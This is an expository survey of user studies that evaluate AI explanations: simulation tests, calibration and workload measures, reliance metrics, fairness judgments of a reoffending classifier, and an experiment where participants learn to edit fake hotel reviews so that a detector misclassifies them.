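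In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) set out the design that many later researchers have followed. They pointed out that three earlier studies had used the same items for explaining and testing. In their own forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. Participants then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. They couldn't look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for altered inputs, first without explanations of the original inputs and then with them.

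The researchers also chose cases so that the model was right half the time, so people who knew the true answer couldn't do well just by assuming the model was right. They also made people answer every question. Otherwise, an explanation that covers very few cases, as some anchors do, could look good because people answered only when it applied.

Undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics gave 2,166 answers across the 39 tests. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned over $50,000. Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a prototype method, which shows the most similar known case, and a decision boundary method, which shows step by step how to change the input until the decision flips. They also tested a composite of all four. The table shows how many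 percentage points accuracy changed after people saw explanations. The researchers grouped the same answers once by type of data and once by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
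| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on tabular data, from a baseline of about 71%, and prototypes in the counterfactual test, from about 63%. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result by chance. The estimates are also imprecise, and the 95% interval for LIME's 11-point gain runs from about 2 to 20. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but nobody went through the material twice without explanations, so practice could account for some of it. Since most of the changes are small, practice probably didn't help much. The results are weak evidence that LIME helps with tabular data, and little reason to think that the other methods help in general.

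One failure fits a weakness of anchors that also affects the loan classifier. The anchor for a positive film review was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word, so the anchor no longer applied and didn't indicate that the prediction had become negative. Users gave 13 answers to this item after seeing explanations from the various methods, and only 7 were right.

The forward test also seems hard for local explanations. People had to extract general patterns from 16 explained cases and remember them, which some said was difficult. Hase and Bansal didn't use a method such as SP-LIME to pick informative examples, partly because two of their other methods had no equivalent. LIME and anchors might have done better with examples picked that way.

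### Self-rated understanding

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them. Hase and Bansal had people rate explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On tabular data, the composite method scored 5.1, second to LIME, yet it raised people's accuracy at predicting the system's output by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal also checked whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the altered case correctly. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for tabular data was nearly the same. A high rating therefore can't replace a test of users' predictions, though Hase and Bansal note that this result doesn't prove ratings are useless.

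Users' ratings of an explanation can differ from their comprehension scores because a rating records whether the explanation seems to give reasons. A user who misunderstands the explanation may still find those reasons clear.

More recently, researchers have applied simulation to language models that explain their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design, with both people and language models making the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare feature attributions put into words with reasons the model wrote itself. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hong and Roth made the same comparison and found the model's own reasoning considerably more useful for prediction. The same paper warns that language models used in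 place of human readers can bypass the explanations. A model that can predict the output without an explanation is a poor test of whether that explanation would help a person.

### How readers use attributions

A simulation score doesn't show how someone arrived at a prediction. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's outputs from tables with five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some students saw signed attributions, with bars pointing towards one class or the other, while others saw only importance scores, which showed how much each feature supported the prediction but not how much any feature counted against it.

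Everyone who saw signed attributions roughly added up the bars. People who saw importance scores used more varied strategies. Some looked at the most important features and recalled earlier cases with similar values. Some guessed which way each feature pushed the prediction and added up the results. A few treated the scores as if they were the features themselves and decided, for instance, that a wine belonged to one class whenever acidity had a higher importance score than alcohol. Others got confused and ignored the explanation. Like people who had no explanation, they picked a few features that seemed to matter and disregarded the rest.

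The researchers then tested 335 people online. Each person trained on ten cases and predicted 18 with explanations and 18 without, then repeated this in a second session, except that one group never saw explanations. People who had trained with explanations generally predicted better than this group even after the researchers took the explanations away, though which differences were significant varied by dataset. This is better evidence of learning than a before-and-after comparison, because the group without explanations got the same practice.

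It also shows why it matters whether participants can see the attributions during the test. With the attributions on the screen, every participant whose answers fitted a strategy appeared to be adding up the bars. Without them, only 32% to 65% still seemed to reason that way, depending on the dataset, and the rest went back to a few favourite features. Because the bars add up to the output by design, participants who can see them may score well without understanding much about the model.

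CoAX itself is a mathematical model of these strategies. It assumes that people remember past cases and compare the new one with them. The weight of a remembered case is:

S = e^(−αd + A), where A = −0.5 ln t

Here d is the distance between the cases, α is how sharply the person distinguishes them, and t is the time since the person saw the remembered case. A case four times as old therefore counts half as much, and the person forgets it once A falls below a threshold. The predicted probability of an answer is its share of the total weight. The strategies compare different things, such as a fixed set of features or the most important features in each case. For signed attributions, CoAX instead adds them up and converts the sum into a probability.

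Rawshan and colleagues say that CoAX fits people's decisions better than standard machine learning models do, and it does on one of their measures, the likelihood of people's actual answers. The results are mixed on their other measure, the Bayesian information criterion, which also penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. A small neural network scored better than CoAX when people had signed attributions (21.3 against 25.7), while CoAX scored slightly better when they had importance scores or no explanation. CoAX also reproduced people's average accuracy very closely across conditions, but its parameters came from the same people's answers, so this result doesn't show how well it would predict the accuracy of new readers.

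Random guessing was the best fit for 14% of participants. The strategies came from students, and every task had two classes and five features. The researchers recommend using CoAX to suggest hypotheses, which others should then test on real people. One such hypothesis is that adding features makes a model harder to predict without explanations, but not with signed attributions.

### Confidence and calibration

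Confidence can refer to several beliefs. The loan applicant may be confident that the bank's classifier is accurate, that she has read the LIME explanation correctly, or that the bank would have approved her without the loan. She could be right about the first two and still wrong about the last. A question such as "How confident are you?" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the belief.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, eight of which recorded people's confidence in their own decisions. High confidence is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the person is right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 50 answers should get about 40 right.

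The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident person. It can miss large errors, though. Suppose someone gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets six right, then ten with 60% confidence and gets nine right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the difference is zero, even though this person is overconfident about one set and underconfident about the other. A better measure groups the answers by confidence and averages the size of the gaps:

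calibration error = Σ (nᵦ / N) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|

N is the number of answers, and nᵦ is the number in group b. In the example, both gaps are 30 points, so the calibration error is 30 points.

Measuring calibration requires people to state their confidence as a probability. Many questionnaires instead use a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and "agree" doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Good calibration also isn't the same as understanding, since someone who guesses on every yes/no question and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

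In a study by Green and Chen, people who were more confident in their performance did worse, according to *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020).

### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers originally developed for aviation. People rate a task on six scales by marking a line with 20 divisions, and each mark converts to a score from 0 to 100. The questions below paraphrase those in *Investigating the Task Load* (2025), and the ratings and weights are invented for a person who has just read some attribution charts.

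| Scale | Question | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding was it? | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding was it? | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed was the pace? | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is bad) | 50 | 3 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 70 | 4 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | 55 | 1 |

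The weights come from 15 questions, one for each pair of scales, in which the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it. The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which gives 64 here. The raw score is the average of the ratings, which is 50.

Researchers often skip the weights to save time. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the weighted and raw scores. The raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same, and Hart concluded that researchers could use either. The choice can still matter in tests of explanations. If a more complicated chart raised this person's mental demand by ten points and changed no other rating, the weighted score would rise by 3.3 points and the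 raw score by 1.7. The raw score rises less because it counts physical demand as much as mental demand, although physical demand hardly varies when people read charts.

Hart also lists some general weaknesses. A task seems easier after a hard one, and people adjust their use of the scale to the tasks in the experiment. The six scales are often correlated. Nobody has established a score above which workload is too high, so a researcher can say that one explanation took more work than another, but not that it took too much. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) rates the questionnaire's development at 38% on a checklist of good practice.

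High workload doesn't necessarily mean poor performance. Hart points out that people may do well at a difficult task by working very hard, and that watching a screen where almost nothing happens can be exhausting. Researchers need to measure performance as well as workload, or they might reject a demanding explanation that helps people or keep an easy one that doesn't.

Response time is easier to record and doesn't depend on people's opinions, but it is ambiguous. People may respond slowly because they are confused or because they are checking the explanation carefully, and quickly because they find it easy or have given up. Hase and Bansal excluded one participant for finishing implausibly quickly. Longer explanations also take longer to read, even if every sentence is simple. Response time is therefore most informative alongside accuracy and a workload rating.

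### Reliance

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that someone can distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway, or trust it highly just because it tends to agree with them. Questionnaires measure trust, while researchers measure reliance by comparing people's decisions with the advice they received. The basic measures are:

- agreement, the share of all final decisions that match the advice;
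- switching, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer;
- over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that the person follows;
- under-reliance, the share of right recommendations that the person rejects;
- appropriate reliance, the share of all recommendations that the person either follows when they are right or rejects when they are wrong.

Suppose people make 100 yes/no decisions with advice that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, they follow 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 76 right ones and 16 wrong ones.

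| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Over-reliance | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under-reliance | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

In a yes/no task, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, so appropriate reliance is the same as accuracy and stays at 80%. However, explanations made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they followed right advice 37.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and with explanations the gap was only 15 points. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report no effect, and one who measured only agreement would report that explanations made people more willing to use the advice.

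Accuracy stays the same with explanations only because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. If people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates but 60 of the 100 recommendations were right, explanations would reduce accuracy from 72.5% to 65%. If 95 were right, explanations would raise it from about 86% to 91%. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanation look harmful or helpful by choosing how often the advice is wrong.

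These measures also leave out what people would have decided by themselves. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave an answer, saw the advice and then had a chance to revise. Suppose that in the condition with explanations, 9 of the 16 people who followed wrong advice had already chosen the same wrong answer, while the other 7 had been right and switched. Suppose also that 20 people were initially wrong when the advice was right, and 16 of them switched. Two further measures use only such disagreements:

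- relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people accept right advice after a wrong answer of their own, here 16 of 20, or 80%;
- relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own right answer against wrong advice, here 4 of 11, or 36%.

Ten of the 22 studies took this approach, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and ten used the simpler one. The other two classified cases by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or detrimental. The term "over-reliance" isn't used consistently either. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the number of cases in which advice turned a right answer into a wrong one by the number of all initial disagreements. In the example, that is 7 of 31, or 23%, although the same people followed 80% of the wrong recommendations. Over-reliance figures from two studies can't be compared without checking what each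 study counted.

Asking for an initial answer may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. According to Buçinca and colleagues, Green and Chen found that people made the best final decisions when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice. People may not do this in ordinary use, so an experiment that asks for initial answers could underestimate over-reliance.

### Predicting a model and deciding with it

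Simulation is a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the real one. Buçinca and colleagues tested how well it does this in two experiments that used the same 24 pictures of food. A simulated AI judged whether each plate exceeded a certain percentage of fat, and was right 75% of the time. The experiments used two kinds of local explanation. One showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

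In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. They did equally well with either kind of explanation, but they trusted the AI more and preferred it when it showed example plates, and they found ingredient lists more mentally demanding. In the real task, a different group judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with both advice and explanations from the AI. These 65 people trusted the AI more and preferred it when it showed ingredient lists. But when its advice was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with example plates. Because the questions were yes/no, their other answers all matched the wrong advice, so over-reliance was 52% with ingredient lists and 37% with example plates.

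Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, because people shown ingredient lists did slightly better when the advice was right. The proxy task didn't reveal the difference in over-reliance, and in the real task people preferred the kind of explanation with which they caught fewer errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

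The comparison has a weakness that Hase and Bansal's design avoids. People in the proxy task knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always assuming the AI was right, but they averaged only 64%. Their equal scores with the two kinds of explanation may therefore be weak evidence of how well they could have predicted the AI. This doesn't affect the results on real decisions, where people relied most heavily on wrong advice when they saw the explanation they trusted more.

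Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forced people to study the explanations, while people making real decisions could simply accept the advice. A third study gives this some support. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the example plates, as people in the proxy task had. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, the students who thought aloud for Rawshan and colleagues may have used more careful strategies than people who are just trying to make a decision.

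## Judging whether a reoffending classifier is fair

Researchers can check answers in a simulation test by running the model, but a fairness judgment usually has no right answer, since two people can understand a classifier equally well and still disagree about whether it is fair. Dodge and colleagues partly avoided this problem in 2019 by using a classifier with known faults and checking whether people gave it lower fairness ratings where the faults were. They compared two local and two global styles of explanation on the same predictions.

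### A classifier with two faults

Dodge and colleagues used data from the news organisation ProPublica, which reported in 2016 that COMPAS was racially biased. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The researchers kept only the data on black and white defendants, and their logistic regression was right about 67.1% of the time.

The regression converts its total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The coefficient for being black was 0.177, so the model added 0.177 to z for every black defendant. This model-wide bias is the first fault. To reduce it, the researchers processed the training data with an existing method and retrained the model. The coefficient became −0.036, and accuracy hardly changed (67.6%).

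The second fault is that, for some individual defendants, changing only their race flips the prediction. Dodge and colleagues call this disparate impact, although the term more often refers to unequal outcomes between groups. These cases must be close calls, because adding the race coefficient of 0.177 to z moves a probability of 50% only to 54.4%. Race can therefore decide the prediction only for black defendants who score between 50% and 54.4%, and for white defendants who score between 45.6% and 50%. The researchers found 23 affected cases among roughly a thousand. The model's confidence in those predictions averaged 52% and never exceeded 54%.

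A global explanation can show that race counts against black defendants, but a reader needs local information to know which defendants' predictions depended on it. A race coefficient near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, because other features can carry some of the same information as race.

### Four explanations of one prediction

One of the defendants, whom the researchers called Iliana, was a black woman aged 18 to 29, charged with a misdemeanour. She had a juvenile record but no prior adult convictions. The original model predicted that she would reoffend. The table gives part of the explanation for her case in each style.

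| Style | Scope | Part of Iliana's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature influence | Global | African-American (+), Caucasian (0), aged 18–29 (++++), aged 30–39 (+) |
| Training-data percentages | Global | 55% of African-American and 40% of Caucasian defendants reoffended |
| Counterfactual | Local | If she had been Caucasian, the prediction would have been that she would not reoffend |
| Similar cases | Local | The training data contained ten people identical to her, six of whom reoffended |

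The plus signs show that race counts, but much less than youth. But they are rounded coefficients, so a reader can't add them up to find out whether race decided Iliana's case. The training-data percentages are more misleading. They describe the defendants in the records, not the model. The gap between the two racial groups is 15 percentage points, whereas changing someone's race in the original model moves the score by at most 4.4 points. A reader could easily conclude that race matters far more to the model than it does.

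The similar cases don show that race affected the prediction. They do suggest that the prediction was a close call, since four of the ten identical people didn't reoffend. Only the counterfactual shows directly that race made a difference. But when changing a person's race wouldn't flip the prediction, a reader might wrongly conclude from the counterfactual that the model ignores race. Wachter and colleagues warned of the same mistake in their example of white law students.

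Dodge and colleagues adapted the four styles from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), which used explanations written by hand for invented decisions on matters such as loans, promotions and insurance. The original feature influence style was local, listing how much each fact about an applicant had counted for or against them. Dodge and colleagues made it global by showing the influence of every possible value, with an asterisk beside the defendant's own. They also replaced the single similar person in the original case-based style with a percentage whenever the data contained exact matches. Results from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable, even for styles with the same name.

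### What the ratings showed

In September 2018, Dodge and colleagues recruited 160 crowd workers in the United States. Each of the eight conditions paired one of the two models (original or retrained) with one of the four styles, with an average of 20 people per condition. Each person judged six defendants, two of whom were affected by the second fault. They first made their own prediction, then saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and rated their agreement with "How the software made the prediction was fair" from 1 to 7.

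People rated the retrained model fairer than the original (p = 0.03) and rated affected cases much less fair than unaffected ones (p < 0.001). The gap between affected and unaffected cases was wider with the two local styles, as the researchers had expected.

The evidence for that last result is thin. The overall interaction between style and type of case was only marginal (p = 0.07). One pairwise contrast was significant, between counterfactuals and feature influence (p = 0.02). Two others, counterfactuals against training-data percentages and similar cases against feature influence, each had p = 0.07. Four styles make six pairs, and a standard Bonferroni correction for six comparisons would require p below about 0.008, which none of these contrasts reaches.

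The researchers had also predicted a three-way interaction, in which counterfactuals would do most to expose affected cases in the original model. This interaction was not significant at first (p = 0.66), but became so (p = 0.03) after they added people's views on using race and machine learning to the analysis. They had started with more interactions and removed those that weren't significant, which tends to make the remaining p-values look stronger than they are. Need for cognition made no difference, so they dropped it from the analysis.

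The pattern is still believable. Two thirds of participants thought it unfair to use race in predicting crime, and a counterfactual that mentioned race lowered their ratings. The remaining third, who considered it fair or were neutral, didn't rate the original model as less fair than the retrained one, and presumably saw nothing wrong with a prediction that depended on race.

Participants who trusted machine learning also gave higher fairness ratings in general, and their ratings were higher still when they had a global explanation. Compared with explanations that showed similar cases, the difference was significant for explanations that showed feature influence (p = 0.01) but not for those that showed training-data percentages (p = 0.10). Some participants gave reasons largely unrelated to the defendant or the explanation, such as the size of the dataset or the objectivity of data. Dodge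 and colleagues call these attitudes prior positions, but they measured them after the six cases, so the explanations may also have influenced the attitudes.

Even if local styles do have an advantage, it may have little to do with their being local. Only the counterfactual for an affected case showed people that race had changed the outcome. A global explanation could have shown this too, for instance by stating that race decides the prediction for about 2% of defendants and listing the scores at which this happens. The affected cases were also all close calls, while the unaffected ones came from the whole range of scores. Someone who read that only six of ten identical people had reoffended might have called the prediction unfair because the evidence was weak, without thinking about race. Comparing the affected cases with unaffected close calls would have separated these two reasons.

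### Why a fairness rating is not a test of detection

Suppose one participant distrusts all statistical prediction and gives every defendant's prediction a 2. Her ratings of the two affected cases are low even though she hasn't noticed the fault. A second participant reads that Iliana's race decided the prediction but gives it a 6 because he thinks race is a legitimate factor. He has detected the fault but doesn't object to it. Dodge and colleagues compared each person's ratings of affected and unaffected cases. This comparison shows that the first participant's low ratings aren't a response to the fault, but it doesn't show that the second participant detected it.

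A direct test would be to ask people whether the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been of the other race. Each of the six cases has a right answer, so researchers could count how often people spot an affected case and how often they wrongly suspect an unaffected one. They could then ask about fairness separately.

Ratings also respond to things other than the model's behaviour. In experiments by Binns and colleagues, 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, for a series of invented cases, and the style made little difference to their judgments of justice. When another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same rejected applicant, the style mattered a good deal, and they tended to rate explanations that cited a similar case as the least just. In one example, a driver learned that she had missed the cheapest insurance because a similar customer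 had later had an accident. People may object to being judged by what somebody else did, and they object more when they can see an alternative. But the cases were invented, so there was no classifier that could be more or less biased, and the researchers said they weren't studying how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic.

Explanations can make a classifier seem fairer, which is a doubtful benefit if it is unfair. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they got clear, individual reasons for it, whether a person or a machine had made it. Results comparing global and local explanations are less consistent. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, summarise work by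 Lee and colleagues in which explaining a system's general procedure did not increase perceived fairness, while explaining individual outcomes had mixed effects. This seems to conflict with the idea that global explanations reassure people, though Dodge and colleagues found such reassurance mainly among people who already trusted machine learning.

Lower ratings don't necessarily lead to better decisions either. In an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations that highlighted protected features such as gender made people consider a model less fair. People who thought it less fair overrode it more often, including when this made the decisions less fair.

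### Can people find the bias?

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people could detect bias. They gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard about a program that recommends vacancies. The researchers had built biases into synthetic data, so they knew the right answers. The dashboard was a global display that compared groups on four measures of fairness, such as how often each group got a recommendation, and combined these into an overall score. Participants chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and named the group that was worst off.

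Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 answered incorrectly, and 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by naming an attribute ("gender") instead of a group. Time spent on the task predicted success, but scores on a test of understanding and people's ratings of their own understanding did not. The median score on that test was only 43%, even after people had used the dashboard. People could do the task without much understanding because the home page showed the fairness scores of any group they selected, and finding the lowest score doesn't require knowing what it measures. This suggests that a global display can help people find a bias they can't explain and perhaps couldn't correct sensibly.

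Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, showed people a global display of bias while they made decisions. The 48 participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates based on the COMPAS records. They did this without help, with advice from a simulated AI, and with both the advice and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The chart is designed to use a variant of permutation importance, though the numbers shown in the experiment were random. The method starts with S, the difference between two ethnic groups in how often the model's positive predictions are right. A feature's contribution to the bias is the amount S drops when that feature's values are shuffled. If S were 12 percentage points and fell to 5 after shuffling prior convictions, prior convictions would contribute 7.

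Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Their overall accuracy was about 60% in every condition, but the average gap between their accuracy on black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points without help to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. The researchers conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, but also found that it made the system significantly harder to use.

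The unequal numbers of decisions could explain the fall in the gap. People made 8 decisions without help, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured each person's gap as an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as bias, and these differences are larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who has a 60% chance of getting each case right would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, which is close to what the experiment found. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation showed no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but it is hard to see how the effect could be negligible. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a global display of bias makes people fairer.

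Local explanations can hide a bias as well as expose one. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had 294 people choose between job candidates in 60 pairs, with advice from a supposed AI on only the middle 20. Whenever a pair consisted of a man and a woman, the AI recommended the man in some conditions and the woman in others, regardless of their qualifications. Some participants also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better. For pairs of a man and a woman, these explanations were false, because the recommendation depended only on gender.

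Only 8 of the 294 participants detected the gender bias. The researchers asked an open question about whether people had noticed anything, which probably missed some who had a vague suspicion, but the number is still very low. When the two candidates had comparable qualifications, people followed the advice 70% of the time. In the last 20 pairs, those who had seen advice without explanations leaned towards the gender it had favoured. Those who had seen counterfactuals leaned towards the other gender, which is still a bias rather than a correction. It isn't obvious why the groups differed, since hardly anyone had noticed the bias and reported trust was about the same in both.

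Iliana's counterfactual, by contrast, named race. Goyal and colleagues studied this difference in 2023 with a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan on time. They trained it to be biased against women. One version used gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university as a proxy, since some of the universities were women's colleges. Participants judged ten applicants with the model's predictions, and some also saw a local explanation, a chart of how much each feature counted towards the prediction. The researchers didn't mention fairness until after all ten cases, whereas Dodge and colleagues' participants had to think about it after every prediction.

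The charts helped people notice the bias when they showed gender, but not when the model used university instead. With both versions of the model, people who saw charts followed its biased predictions more often, so their decisions were less fair even when they had noticed the bias. Before a second set of ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model favoured one gender, and told some of them how strongly each university was associated with gender. These facts describe the model or its data as a whole, and no single applicant's chart contained them. With the version that used university, people who got both facts, or the first fact and the charts, became more aware of the unfairness. They also predicted more often that women would repay on time, which made their decisions fairer.

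## Learning to fool a detector of fake hotel reviews

People bring opinions about race and gender to a fairness experiment, so it is hard to separate what an explanation taught them from what they already believed. Using fake hotel reviews avoids much of this problem. Most people can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, but fairly simple classifiers can tell them apart, so someone who becomes good at predicting or fooling such a classifier has probably learned how during the experiment.

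### Why readers start with so little knowledge

The reviews in these experiments come from a collection that Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) describe in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, they paid 400 people a dollar each to write a fake review of one of 20 Chicago hotels. The writers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive review. For comparison, the researchers collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels.

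Three students then tried to tell which of 160 reviews were fake. They got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right, and only the best of them did significantly better than chance. The best classifier was nearly 90% accurate. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the researchers later added 800 negative reviews, half of them fake, and people did slightly better on these (61%).

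The students' beliefs about fake reviews were not very accurate. All three called too many reviews genuine, and one did so for nearly nine in ten. They agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. By contrast, anyone can tell from a film review whether the critic liked the film, and that usually matches the classifier's output.

Classifiers find patterns in the hotel reviews that are not obvious. For example, the word "Chicago" is a sign of a fake. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) explain in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while people who were there name specific places. Fake reviews also refer more to things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and genuine ones say more about the location or the size of the bathroom.

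These accuracy figures apply to fakes that people wrote more than a decade ago. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people were 50.8% accurate at identifying product reviews written by language models, and language models acting as judges did no better. A detector trained for this may do better, though research that Meng and colleagues cite suggests that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the fakes is unknown. The hotel experiments are still useful because they test what people can learn about a detector, which doesn't depend on whether it would catch today's fakes.

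### The editing experiment

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people to predict the outputs of two detectors and to fool them. One detector, a logistic regression on the words in a review, was 87.8% accurate. The other was BERT, a neural network trained first on large amounts of general text and then on the reviews, which was 89.8% accurate. The 173 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, were split into seven groups of about 25. Each group worked with one detector and had either one kind of explanation or none.

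Every participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each training review, the participant:

1. predicted whether the detector had classified it as genuine or fake;
2. saw the detector's output and its confidence, along with an explanation in the form of highlighted words (except in the control groups);
3. had three minutes to edit the review so that the confidence fell, and if possible until the output flipped.

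The output, confidence and highlights updated after each edit, so participants could test their guesses immediately. The test reviews worked the same way but without explanations. One test review followed every two training reviews, to avoid the memory problems that Hase and Bansal's participants had reported.

Participants weren't allowed to change the experience a review described. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but couldn't invent unfriendly staff. They earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct prediction and 20 cents for each flip. On average they made 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the detector's output for about 225 different texts. The control groups got this feedback too, which makes the experiment a fairly demanding test of what explanations add to trial and error.

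### Two local explanations and a linear student

For BERT, Arora and colleagues tested two local explanations, LIME and integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published integrated gradients in 2017. The method starts from a reference input x′, such as a blank text, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The attribution of feature i is:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

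The integral is the average slope of the output f with respect to that feature along the line. The method multiplies this average by the change in the feature. The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for x and x′.

The loan classifier illustrates this if we let its features take values between 0 and 1. The formula 0.4 + 0.3I − 0.2E + 0.4IE gives the right score for all four applicants. Along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), the slope for income rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 and averages 0.5. The slope for the existing loan rises from −0.2 to +0.2 and averages zero. The attributions are therefore 0.5 and 0, the same as the Shapley values with (0,0) as the reference applicant. As before, they don't show what changing one feature would do, which a participant needs to know before she deletes a word.

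To get a global explanation, the researchers ran BERT on about 13,700 more reviews from TripAdvisor and trained a linear surrogate model, the "student", to reproduce its outputs. They didn't need to know which reviews were really fake. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the extra reviews, but this figure may overstate how well it captured BERT's behaviour. Most reviews on TripAdvisor are presumably genuine, and if BERT had classified 80% of them as genuine, a student that always output "genuine" would have agreed with it 80% of the time.

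The student model has one fixed coefficient for each word. One group saw each review with its words highlighted according to these coefficients. Another group saw the same highlights and a list of cue words, which were the 20 words with the largest coefficients for each class.

### What participants learned

No explanation made people significantly better at predicting the detector's output. The table shows the results for BERT. The last column is the average fall in the detector's confidence, in percentage points.

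| Explanation during training | Correct predictions | Flips, training reviews | Flips, test reviews | Confidence reduction, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student's coefficients | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student's coefficients and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

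People who had seen the cue words flipped the detector's label on nearly a third of the test reviews, about two and a half times as many as the control group. But their predictions were no better than the other participants'.

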